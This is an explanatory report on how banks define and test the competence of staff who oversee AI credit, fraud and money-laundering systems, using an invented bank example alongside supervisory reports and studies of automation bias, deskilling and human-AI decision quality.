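# Defining and testing AI competence for oversight roles in banks

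## How AI recommendations reach decisions in a bank, and who oversees them

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide which businesses and households get a loan, which payments look like fraud and which customers may be laundering money. Usually the software produces a recommendation or a warning, and an employee decides what to do. Sometimes, mostly with small consumer loans, the output takes effect before any employee reviews it. The bank is responsible for the result in both cases, so it assigns people to review AI outputs, approve or test the systems, or answer for their results. Any post with one of these duties is an oversight role.

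Most of these posts existed long before the current AI systems, but the work has changed. When it changes faster than the knowledge and abilities of the person in the post, a competence lag develops. These people work in very different parts of a bank, and the easiest way to find them is to follow one recommendation from the data that goes into it to the auditor who may open the file a year later.

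### One loan application, from data to later review

Aldermoor Bank and its figures are invented for this example. It is a mid-sized bank in the euro area that receives about 6,000 applications a year for small-business loans of €20,000 to €250,000. A model recommends approving or refusing each application and, if it recommends approval, also recommends a price for the loan. One of twenty credit officers then decides the case.

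Suppose a joinery firm asks Aldermoor for €80,000 to buy a machine. Aldermoor collects the firm's accounts, a year of its bank transactions and its record with credit agencies, and a document-reading tool copies the figures from the accounts into the application file. Some real banks already use generative AI for this step. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes a medium-sized commercial bank that built such a tool for the staff who approve small-business loans. The tool cut the time for a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes, but it extracted financial data with just over 80% accuracy. Taken at face value, that figure means nearly one item in five could be wrong before any credit model uses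 the data.

Aldermoor's credit model consists of decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. The software learned them from past loans that customers did or did not repay. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI’s impact on banking*, found tree-based models to be the main type for credit scoring among 13 banks that attended workshops with the European Central Bank (ECB). The output is a probability *p* that the borrower will default within a year, and two fixed rules turn it into a recommendation. If *p* is above 8%, refuse. Otherwise approve, at an annual interest rate of

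$$r = 5.5\% + p \times 0.5$$

where 5.5% covers funding, running costs and profit, and 0.5 is the share of the loan that Aldermoor expects to lose in a default. The joinery firm scores 4%, so the rate is 7.5%. The credit officer's screen shows "approve, 7.5%" and the handful of inputs that moved the score most.

Suppose the document tool counted a one-off insurance payout as ordinary sales. Without the payout, the same model would put the risk at 10% and the recommendation would change to refusal. But the officer's screen looks the same as it would for a sound application. The model calculated correctly from a wrong number, and only someone who compares the inputs with the accounts will notice the error.

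The credit officer holds the decision right here, which is the formal authority to accept, change, refuse or stop something. She can follow the recommendation, depart from it (an override), or pass a doubtful file to someone with more expertise or authority (an escalation). Aldermoor asks for a written reason when she overrides the model, but asks for nothing when she agrees with it.

Later review is slower and relies on worse information. Each month the manager who owns the system looks at approval rates, overrides and early missed payments. The Financial Stability Board recommends that banks track overrides, look for patterns in them, and correct both the AI system and the way people oversee it. But a bad approval may take a year or more to turn into a default, and a wrongful refusal never appears in the outcome data because nobody observes how the refused firm would have repaid.

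The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that the participating banks' fraud models run in real time and raise alerts, which expert investigators follow up. Money-laundering alerts work in much the same way. The analyst who receives them can dismiss false alarms, but she doesn't see criminal payments that the model missed, so somebody else has to look for those, for instance by sampling transactions that raised no alert.

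### The three lines of defence

Banks commonly arrange oversight roles in three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes the risk and runs its own day-to-day controls. The second line is risk management and compliance, which work independently of the business, set standards for it and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else's controls work. Model validation, which independently tests whether a model is fit for its intended use, normally belongs to the second line. Senior managers and the board direct all three lines.

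The exact rights differ from bank to bank, but a typical division looks like this:

| Oversight role | Place | What the person oversees | Typical decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit officer | First line | One loan recommendation at a time | Accept, override or escalate |
| Financial-crime alert analyst | First line, in some banks second | One alert at a time | Close, investigate or escalate |
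| Business owner of the system | First line | The system's results across all cases | Request changes, restrict use, suspend the system |
| Model validator | Second line | Fitness of the model, before launch and at intervals afterwards | Approve, attach conditions or reject |
| Compliance officer | Second line | Fit between the system's use and the bank's legal obligations | Object, demand changes, sometimes veto |
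| Internal auditor | Third line | The work of the other two lines | Report findings and demand a remedy, with no say over single cases |
| Senior manager | Management | The business area that relies on the system | Approve, fund or stop a use of AI |
| Board member | Board | Strategy and the amount of risk the bank will take | Set limits and prohibit uses |

The credit officer can catch the error involving the joinery firm's insurance payout in that one file. The business owner at Aldermoor, the head of small-business lending, may see a cluster of odd defaults a year later. The validator will find the fault only if her tests include the document tool as well as the credit model, and a bank that classes the tool as office software may never ask her to test it. The auditor can discover that nobody tested the tool. A board member gets at most a line in a quarterly report.

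Supervisors do find such gaps in real banks. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), an ECB representative on its Supervisory Board, said they keep meeting "fragmented ownership", in which IT, data science teams, business lines and control functions each hold part of the responsibility, without a clear framework for who is accountable. He also said that an explanation of a model must let decision-makers understand what drives its outputs, risk managers challenge them, auditors review them independently, and senior managers take responsibility for their use. Because these abilities differ, a technical document that satisfies the validator may be no help to the credit officer.

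Oversight by the second and third lines seems less settled. Singh and colleagues wrote that banks were still working to make sure those lines oversee AI adequately, and that further development may be needed. Nine of the 13 workshop banks told the ECB that they had fully integrated AI risk into their existing risk management function. How sensible that is depends on whether the function has the skills, and the ECB noted that nobody had yet measured how effective the new arrangements were. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports, however, that the regulator found firms that added governance only after deployment. Several of the posts in the table also carry legal duties.

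### Approving, intervening and setting limits

At Aldermoor a person approves every output. The Financial Stability Board calls this "human-in-the-loop" and considers it suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. With a "human-on-the-loop", the system acts by itself and a person steps in periodically or only when necessary, for example when the system reports low confidence in its output. For highly autonomous systems, the Board describes a "human-in-command", who decides how much autonomy the system gets, sets limits on its actions and manages its overall impact.

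A small change at Aldermoor would move the bank from one form to another. Suppose it let the model approve loans under €50,000 by itself whenever the default probability was below 2%. Credit officers would then see one of those files only if a warning sent it to them. Someone would also have to choose the €50,000 and 2% limits. Choosing limits for a thousand firms whose accounts nobody will read is a different skill from judging one joinery firm's accounts, and a credit officer who is good at judging accounts may never have set a limit.

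Banks can combine these forms of oversight with other safeguards. A kill switch lets a person halt a system or restrict what it does. Contestability lets a customer appeal a decision, such as a refused loan. As the number of systems grows, a bank may also use AI to monitor its other AI systems and have people respond to the warnings.

The ECB found that banks interpreted "human in the loop" in varied ways. Of the nine banks that answered the question for credit scoring, four said that AI supports the decision but does not make it, one reported manual review of AI decisions, one reported no human in the loop, and three described some other arrangement. In some cases the human only explained the credit decision to customers who asked, and had no power over the AI's output.

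The Financial Stability Board considers oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Aldermoor's credit officers have the authority, but their incentive is doubtful because they must write an explanation when they disagree with the model and not when they agree. The Board suggests that banks investigate reviewers who consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations, a habit known as rubber-stamping. However, a long run of approvals proves little by itself, because a careful reviewer would also approve many recommendations in a row if the system were accurate.

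### How widely banks use AI in 2026

More than 90% of the large banks supervised by the ECB use AI tools, and 85% use generative AI, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), which its top banking supervisor presented to euro-area finance ministers in November. These figures count any use, from document analysis to customer service.

AI in credit decisions is much rarer, at least in slightly older data. The ten banks in the ECB workshops that used AI for credit scoring made up about 67% of the large banks that had reported such systems in production, which implies a total of only about fifteen. The same calculation gives roughly 38 banks for fraud detection. Singh and colleagues put the number of large banks that reported in 2024 at 110, so perhaps one in seven had AI credit scoring in production and one in three had AI fraud detection. Both shares have probably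 risen since. None of the workshop banks used generative AI for either purpose, though it is starting to be used in preparing credit files, as in the small-business lending tool that the Financial Stability Board describes.

The UK evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 86% of 196 firms use AI, up from 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two rounds, that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the sector. There is less data elsewhere. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reported in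 Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), found that only 24% of 130 central banks and financial authorities collect data on the industry's AI adoption.

AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with limited human direction, have spread quickly but have little authority. Among the full respondents to the UK survey, 80% had deployed agents. Most of these agents recommend actions and leave the decision to people, Lewis Silkin reports, and only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The euro area seems similar. In an autumn 2026 speech reported by The Brussels Times, ECB president Christine Lagarde said that most current uses involve limited autonomy, though agents are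 beginning to take on more discretion.

The Financial Stability Board describes an agent at one large international bank that looks for new fraud patterns around the clock and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analytics team approves every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Each rule the team reviews will apply to millions of payments, so its work is closer to setting limits than to deciding individual cases. Reviewing individual decisions is harder when agents have more freedom, because an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps, any of which can go wrong. The Board considers real-time human monitoring of these agents' decisions impractical as their use grows.

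A survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries gives a much higher forecast. The research firm FT Longitude conducted it with sponsors SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks. IT-Online reports that 10% of respondents said AI makes autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale today, and 76% expect it to within five years. These results don't necessarily contradict the UK figures, since an ordinary scoring model can decide a loan without an agent, and five years is a long time. But the sponsors have a commercial interest in the results, and the 76% is best read as a statement of intent. The head of credit risk at Tangerine, a Canadian digital bank, said that AI already drives more than 90% of decisions in areas such as retail credit, with very little human involvement, while people stay involved in decisions on high-risk portfolios until the bank has more confidence in the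 technology.

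## What competence lag means and what produces it

*When Banking Changes Faster Than Bankers* (Vedanthi and Moorthy, 2026) defines competence lag as the gap that opens when a job's demands grow faster than its holder's knowledge and skills. Vedanthi is a retired general manager of the Reserve Bank of India. Moorthy is the chief executive of Revature and advises companies on retraining their staff, so he has a professional interest in the problem. Their article is an opinion piece and contains no data on how well bankers oversee AI.

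Their main example is a credit executive with 25 years of experience in underwriting, which means judging whether a borrower is a good enough risk. The executive knows borrowers, industries and economic cycles well. Then an AI system that uses hundreds of variables starts making the recommendations. The executive doesn't need to become a machine-learning specialist, but now has to ask what information the system uses, how it behaves outside normal conditions, whether any variable introduces bias, and when to override it.

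Vedanthi and Moorthy want banks to define the AI competence that each decision-making and oversight role requires, and to assess it through realistic scenarios rather than by course completion alone. They also want banks to record the reasoning behind important AI-supported decisions and to plan who will succeed experienced bankers and technical specialists.

### The argument, and a step it needs

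The reasoning behind these proposals runs roughly as follows:

1. AI changes what a banker must know to do the job well.
2. The banker keeps the formal authority to accept or refuse the result.
3. Qualifications, seniority and past success become weaker evidence of present ability.
4. So some people with authority over AI outputs may be unable to question them, and oversight weakens.

AI clearly changes the job when it supplies the recommendation itself. People mostly keep their authority, though the ECB's workshops revealed cases where the human only explained the decision to customers. In such a bank, the competence that matters is that of whoever approved the system and set its limits.

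The fourth line doesn't follow from the third alone. An accounting degree from 1999 is poor evidence that a credit officer can question a model, but she may have learned how to do it since. The conclusion follows only if people learn on the job more slowly than the job changes, and if nobody else, such as a model validator, catches what they miss. Vedanthi and Moorthy don't argue for either assumption, and the one about learning is more important.

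### When the task changes

At Aldermoor, the invented bank, a credit officer used to read a firm's accounts and form her own view of the risk. Now she checks a finished recommendation. She has to know that the document tool can misread the accounts, and that she can't tell from a default probability of 4% whether the inputs were right.

In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) measured how often jobs change like this by comparing about 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They called a skill new if it appeared in at least 1,000 advertisements in 2019 and was either absent in 2007 or had become 20 times more frequent. When they compared advertisements for the same employer, occupation and area, about 29% of those from 2019 listed at least one new skill. The share was 47% for computer and mathematical jobs and below 20% in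 fields such as education and law.

They also scored each occupation by calculating how much the share of advertisements listing each skill changed between the two years and adding up the changes, whether increases or decreases. The average score is 3.01, and computer occupations score 4.80. The *Online Appendix for "Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers"* (Deming, 2020) gives scores of 3.34 for loan officers, 3.38 for credit analysts, 3.44 for compliance officers and 3.88 for financial managers. The standard deviation across occupations is 1.03, so loan officers are about a third of a standard deviation above the average. These bank jobs changed somewhat faster than average, and financial managers' jobs changed faster than loan officers'. The data end before banks had generative AI, so they can't show how fast the same jobs change now.

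Whether people keep up is a separate question. Deming and Noray model a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. A worker leaves education with an amount of skill *H* and learns a further amount *a* each year, while a share Δ of the job's tasks is new each year and makes old skill less useful. After *n* years, productivity is proportional to

$$(H + na)(1 - \Delta)^n$$

With the made-up values *H* = 1 and *a* = 0.1, if 2% of tasks are new each year, experience raises productivity to 1.63 after ten years. If 8% are new and the worker learns at the same speed, productivity peaks after two years and falls to 0.87 by the tenth, lower than on the first day.

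Deming and Noray tested the model on earnings and found, as the model predicts, that the pay advantage of graduates in computer science, engineering and business is largest when they start work and shrinks quickly afterwards. The race therefore describes some careers reasonably well. But pay is an indirect sign of ability, and nobody has estimated Δ for a credit officer who works with AI.

Vedanthi and Moorthy rely instead on the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, which surveyed more than 1,000 employers in 55 economies. The employers expected 39% of workers' core skills to change by 2030. This forecast covers all industries and concerns what jobs will require, not what workers will be unable to do. Outlook Business' *Is AI The Skill of Future?* notes that the equivalent figure in 2023 was 44%, so employers expected less disruption in 2025 than they had two years earlier,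 even though generative AI had spread rapidly in between.

### When the system changes after training

A gap can also open while the task stays the same. Suppose an Aldermoor officer learns in January that the document tool tends to count one-off insurance payouts as sales. In June the supplier releases a new version that handles these payouts correctly but counts money that owners lend to their own firms as sales. The officer's screen and job description haven't changed, and she keeps checking for insurance payouts and misses the owners' loans.

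Job advertisements would not show this, because Aldermoor would still ask applicants for the same skills. A training record would not show it either, because it would correctly state that she had completed a course on the tool. This may be the quickest way for a gap to open, since a supplier can release several versions in a year. It is also the least researched.

### When unused skill decays

If the officer reads full accounts in only one file out of ten, she may become worse at reading them. This doesn't strictly fit the definition, which describes a role changing beyond what its holder can do, because her ability can decline even if the role stays the same. But the resulting shortfall is the same, and the AI system has again helped to cause it.

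The closest evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then had it active on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

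The same doctors examined different patients before and after. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations almost doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, the gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways. She also points out that the study lacks data on how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which can greatly affect what they find.

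Even on days when the AI tool was active, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. The tool may have made up for only part of the skill that the doctors had lost, or the later patients may have had fewer growths to find.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they had an AI tool, 31.5% while they used it, and 30.0% after the researchers took it away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the harm may fade once the tool is gone. They also acknowledge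 that ordinary improvement over the long trial could have hidden a loss of skill.

A decline that appears within three months and later vanishes would look more like inattention than forgotten skill. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If they are right, a refresher course in reading accounts wouldn't help Aldermoor's officer much. Neither study tested a task like hers, however. The doctors had to find growths with the tool switched off, whereas she has to find errors in the output of a tool that stays on.

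### Problems that look like competence lag

Weak oversight has causes other than competence lag, and they call for other remedies. A bank can distinguish them by imagining someone fully able to question the system in the same post, with the same authority, workload and software. If the problem would disappear, the bank has a competence problem. If the original holder also did the job well before the job changed, the problem is a lag rather than a bad appointment.

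Suppose Aldermoor has money for three model validators but can find only one. She is excellent, yet the document tool waits nine months for its first test because she has a long queue. An equally good substitute would have the same queue. Aldermoor has a shortage of specialists, and more training for the validator would lengthen the delay. (If she then leaves and nobody else understands the models, that is a further problem.)

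One small savings bank doesn't use AI for lending. Its credit officers couldn't explain what a decision tree is, but they judge loans well and have never needed to know for their work. The bank could develop a competence lag as soon as it buys a credit model, but it has none now, even though it may be slow to adopt AI and may lose customers to faster lenders.

Weak governance is easier to confuse with a competence lag, because the person overseeing the tool appears to have failed. Suppose an Aldermoor officer finds misread insurance payouts in six files in one week and correctly concludes that the document tool has a systematic fault. She overrides the six recommendations. But she has no procedure for reporting the fault and nobody has the authority to stop the tool, so it keeps misreading the other nineteen officers' files. Her competence is adequate, but Aldermoor has to name someone who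 can suspend the tool and give her a way to reach that person.

### How much of a lag banks have

An experienced lender might reply that 25 years of lending are the right preparation for questioning a credit model, and this is partly right. An officer who knows joinery firms will find it strange that one increased its sales sharply without new machines or staff, and she'll look for the reason without knowing anything about software. Deming and Noray's data also offer some support. Outside computing and engineering, 29% of entry-level job advertisements asked for a new skill, compared with 24% of those that required four or more years of experience. In computing and engineering, the share stayed at about 41% at every experience level. Senior people in other occupations may depend more on skills that last.

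The case of the Polish doctors is a reason not to take this too far. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told The Hospitalist that they had assumed experienced clinicians would be less affected.

Lending experience also helps mainly with errors that look strange to a lender. Suppose the credit model learned from loans made when interest rates were close to zero, and therefore underrates the risk of firms with variable-rate debt. Every input is correct and every score looks plausible. The officer will find this fault only if she thinks to ask which years the loans came from. Vedanthi and Moorthy accept that experience keeps its value, but argue that current capability matters rather than age. The disagreement is about how many of a model's errors a good lender can see, which will vary from model to model.

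Surveys of banks don't show how large the lag is. Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026) combines answers from 135 people, mostly in senior posts, at large banks with headquarters in 16 countries. A third of the banks gave no training in AI governance or only ad hoc training, and 15% gave all staff regularly refreshed training. In the same survey, 63% of employees used AI every week. The difference between training and use doesn't measure a skills gap, because the survey didn't test whether anyone could find an error in an AI output, and an officer's training or certificates may not reflect that ability.

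The answers also varied with the respondent's role. Among senior executives, 16% described governance that put their bank in Deloitte's top category, while none of the 24 heads of AI governance did. Deloitte, a consultancy, has a commercial interest in AI governance, but the more important limitation here is that it asked about training and procedures, not ability.

The size of the lag in banks is therefore still unknown. A single round of tests could not measure it, because an officer who misses an error today may never have been able to find it. A bank would have to test the same people on cases of similar difficulty before and after it introduces a new system, and compare the errors they catch.

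## What it takes to question an AI output

Oversight competence is the ability to question, accept, escalate, override or stop AI outputs correctly within one's own role. It includes accepting outputs because most outputs of a decent system are right, and an officer who delays or refuses correct ones also does harm. The standard depends on the role, so Aldermoor's credit officer doesn't have to be able to validate the model.

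Whether an officer decided correctly depends on what she could have known at the time. Suppose the joinery firm's accounts are sound, the 4% default probability is accurate, and the officer approves the loan. If the firm fails eight months later, her decision was still correct, because about four in a hundred such firms will fail. An officer who approves the file with the misread insurance payout has made a mistake, even if the firm repays the loan in full.

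AI literacy is a general understanding of what AI systems can and cannot do. Vedanthi and Moorthy separate it from competence because an employee can know the terminology and hold a certificate but still be unable to challenge a recommendation in a real case. An officer with AI literacy knows that document tools sometimes misread accounts, but she needs more than that to know that Aldermoor's tool has misread the accounts in front of her.

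Overseeing an AI system competently takes enough banking expertise to notice a strange output and enough knowledge of that system to know where it could have gone wrong. It doesn't require the ability to build one. The data scientist who trained Aldermoor's credit model could explain every branch of its decision trees and still see nothing odd in a joinery firm whose sales rose by a quarter without new staff. A veteran lender would notice, but she may assume that the software copied the sales figure correctly and attribute the increase to a good year for joiners.

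### From expectation to written reason

Questioning an output takes five steps that need different kinds of knowledge. Suppose the joinery firm has six employees and sold €640,000 of work last year. This year it sold €650,000 and received a €150,000 insurance payout, which the document tool counted as sales.

| Step | What the credit officer does | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Form an expectation | Reads the bank transactions before she opens the recommendation, and expects sales of about €650,000 and a fairly high risk | What a joinery firm of this size normally earns |
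| Notice a mismatch | Sees sales of €800,000 and a default probability of only 4% | How far the model's figures usually differ from her own estimates |
| Find out why | Compares the extracted figures with the accounts and finds the payout | Where the sales figure comes from, and how the document tool can go wrong |
| Accept, override or escalate | Asks for a new score with the correct figure, gets 10%, and refuses the loan | The 8% limit, her own decision rights, and who can recalculate a score |
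| Record the reason | Writes down the wrong figure, where it came from and the new score | What an auditor or the tool's owner will need later |

An officer has to form at least a rough expectation of the case before she sees the AI's output, because if she starts with "approve, 7.5%" she has nothing of her own to compare it with. Aldermoor's officers each handle about 300 applications a year, little more than one per working day, so they have time to do this for every application. A fraud analyst with hundreds of alerts a day doesn't, and can only form expectations about types of case.

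A mismatch doesn't prove that the AI is wrong. The joinery firm might have won a large contract, in which case the model is right and the officer's estimate is out of date. If she overrides the model without investigating the mismatch, she is only substituting her own guess for the model's. That investigation depends most on knowing the particular system.

Finding an error also doesn't give her the right answer. She knows sales are €150,000 too high, but she can't work out in her head how this affects the default probability. For a stronger firm, the correction might change nothing. If she can't get a new score, she should escalate the file. She should also report the fault to the system's business owner.

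A recorded reason of only "disagree with score" would not help anyone who opens the file a year later. Aldermoor doesn't require a written reason for agreeing with the score, so an approval that followed half an hour of checking looks the same in the file as one that took ten seconds.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. There are four possible outcomes:

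| | The person accepts | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Correct decision | False alarm: the person spoils a good recommendation |
| **The AI is wrong** | Missed error | Hit: the person catches the error |

Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 recommendations at Aldermoor are right and 100 are wrong, and that rejecting a recommendation means making the opposite decision. An officer who accepts everything makes 900 correct decisions, the same number the bank would get by following the AI without her. If a faulty software release raises the number of wrong recommendations to 300, she'll accept those too. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes people more likely to do this.

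An officer who overrides every AI output catches all 100 errors but also rejects all 900 good recommendations. Hardly anyone goes that far. Psychologists call the milder form algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the person.

Between these extremes, whether the officer helps depends on both her hits and her false alarms. If she catches 60 of the 100 errors and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 good recommendations, she makes 915 correct decisions, compared with 900 for the model alone. If she catches the same 60 but wrongly rejects 90, she makes 870, and Aldermoor would have done better without her. The more accurate the model, the harder it is for her to improve on it. When one recommendation in ten is wrong, her hit rate must be more than nine times her false alarm rate, and when one in twenty is wrong, it must be more than nineteen times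 as high.

This count treats all errors as equally costly, but approving a bad loan usually costs a bank more than rejecting a good one. Aldermoor expects to lose half of a loan that defaults, far more than it earns on one that doesn't, so catching a bad approval may justify several false alarms. A high number of overrides doesn't prove that oversight is good, though. The Financial Stability Board suggests that banks investigate patterns of overrides that indicate a pervasive mismatch between people and an AI agent.

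### When reviewers make good advice worse

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argued that a better AI system can lead to worse decisions because people stop checking it. His model gives checking a cost, *C*, and assumes that a check always reveals the right answer. In a simplified version where every recommendation is equally doubtful, a reviewer checks only if

$$\text{chance that the AI is wrong} > C$$

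When *C* is 0.2, the reviewer checks everything if the AI is wrong 25% of the time, and every decision is right. But if the AI is wrong 15% of the time, she checks nothing, and 15% of decisions are wrong.

Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelance platform. Each judged 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a known right answer. One group worked without AI, and the others had an AI tool that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. The recruiters with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and recruiters who had a tool used it on eight of them. The remaining 32 counted towards the results and came without feedback. Accurate recruiters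 earned a bonus of up to $20.

| Tool | Followed the tool | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 | 85% |

The recruiters spent longer checking the weaker tool, but the difference between 75% and 74% correct could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, the group with the weaker tool scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. These results are weak evidence that a worse tool produces better decisions.

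Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out a more worrying result in the table. Recruiters using the 85% accurate tool were right 74% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. Collins thinks they relied on it too little, and he would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. Dell'Acqua's figures imply that in every 100 cases, these recruiters corrected roughly 8 of the tool's 15 errors and turned about 18 of its 85 good recommendations into wrong decisions. This split is only approximate, because the same arithmetic implies that recruiters using the 75% accurate tool caught nearly all its errors, which is hard to believe. But the net loss of about ten correct decisions follows from the two accuracy figures.

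Collins also noticed that the recruiters read that one tool had performed "very well" and the other "well", so the difference in wording may have affected how hard they worked.

Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a check always reveals the right answer, which is its weak point when applied to oversight. Recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, so extra effort could do little to improve on a tool that was right 85% of the time. They had a short file and no way to look up an applicant's score in mathematics. Aldermoor's officer can open the firm's accounts and see whether a payment came from an insurer. She is much better placed to correct an error in the inputs, but perhaps no better placed than the recruiters if she relies on a general feeling about the firm.

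Experience didn't solve the problem. With the tool that was 75% accurate, recruiters who reported considerable experience were right about 76% of the time, against 70% for the others. With the perfect tool, the experienced recruiters did worse, at about 84% against 87%. These subgroups are small, but Dell'Acqua offers a plausible explanation, which is that experienced people depart from the advice more often. That helps when the tool is poor and hurts when it is good.

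The Financial Stability Board recommends countering automation bias with performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. This should make people check more if they respond to incentives as Dell'Acqua's model assumes, but it won't make the checks any better.

### Knowing about a fault without correcting for it

An officer may also know about a system's fault and still let it influence her. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. In summer 2023 they recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

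The researchers first collected data from 528 members of the public, who played the applicants. In the lending version, each applicant received 100 units of play money, which tripled to 300, and could return any amount to the lender. Each banking professional then chose one applicant to lend to from each of twelve pairs. The professional's pay depended on how much one of the chosen applicants had returned. The hiring version was similar, except that pay depended on how many sums the applicant had solved in five minutes.

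About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which system they had, and warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. People followed the generic system as readily as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when the overall grades differed by two points, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following either system, but people with AI earned no more than those without it.

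Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals suffered from algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fits the 55% but is incomplete, because the grades still influenced their choices. Without AI, the professionals had somewhat favoured women. The fair system removed this preference, while the generic system led them to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants. A reviewer can thus reject much of an AI system's advice and still take on its bias. To detect this, a bank would have to compare final decisions for different groups of customers, because counting overrides would not reveal it.

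The experiment also raises a problem with the word "right" in the table of four outcomes. The generic lending system predicted repayment with 92% accuracy and the fair one with 85%, though both figures are probably too high because the researchers had no separate data to test either system on. A person had reason to follow the generic system if they wanted to earn more, and to resist it if they wanted to avoid discrimination. A bank can't fairly score its officers on either standard unless it has stated which errors matter and when officers should override the system. The 13 participants in follow-up interviews and workshops asked for this kind of guidance and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

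### What a lender can know that the model cannot

Neither experiment gave people much information that the AI lacked, but lenders often have some. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) is the best-known field test of whether such information helps. The researchers worked with a company whose AI model recommends credit limits to firms that sell goods to other firms and let them pay later. The sample covered 428 of these lenders and almost 500,000 borrowers between October 2018 and February 2019. A random half of the lenders received an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit "to incorporate your expertise and private information". The other half kept the old screen.

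Lenders with the slider increased their average deviation from the model by 18% more than the other group did, and the borrowers in their portfolios went on to pay more reliably and have better credit scores. The improvement came entirely from very opaque borrowers, meaning private firms without public accounts or social media pages. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private firms on social media. Lenders were also more likely to have written a comment about a borrower when they deviated a lot from the model, which suggests they often knew something specific.

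Where several lenders competed for the same borrower, those with the slider did worse on credit risk but won more sales orders. They may have knowingly accepted risk to gain business. The model's only target was late payment, so a test that used that target as the right answer would count these choices as mistakes.

This experiment differs from Aldermoor's situation. The lenders were suppliers, the loans were short-term and interest-free, and the study followed them for only a few months. One of the researchers also sat on the scoring company's advisory board. More importantly, the experiment changed how easily lenders could depart from the model, but not what they knew. It therefore shows that discretion can be useful, but not which lenders used it well.

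*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. According to the study's slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made the company's lending decisions alone until 2020, and then AI made them alone. In mid-2023, the company brought loan officers back to make decisions using AI recommendations. Chen and colleagues found that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, which is hard to put into a database, such as a borrower's explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

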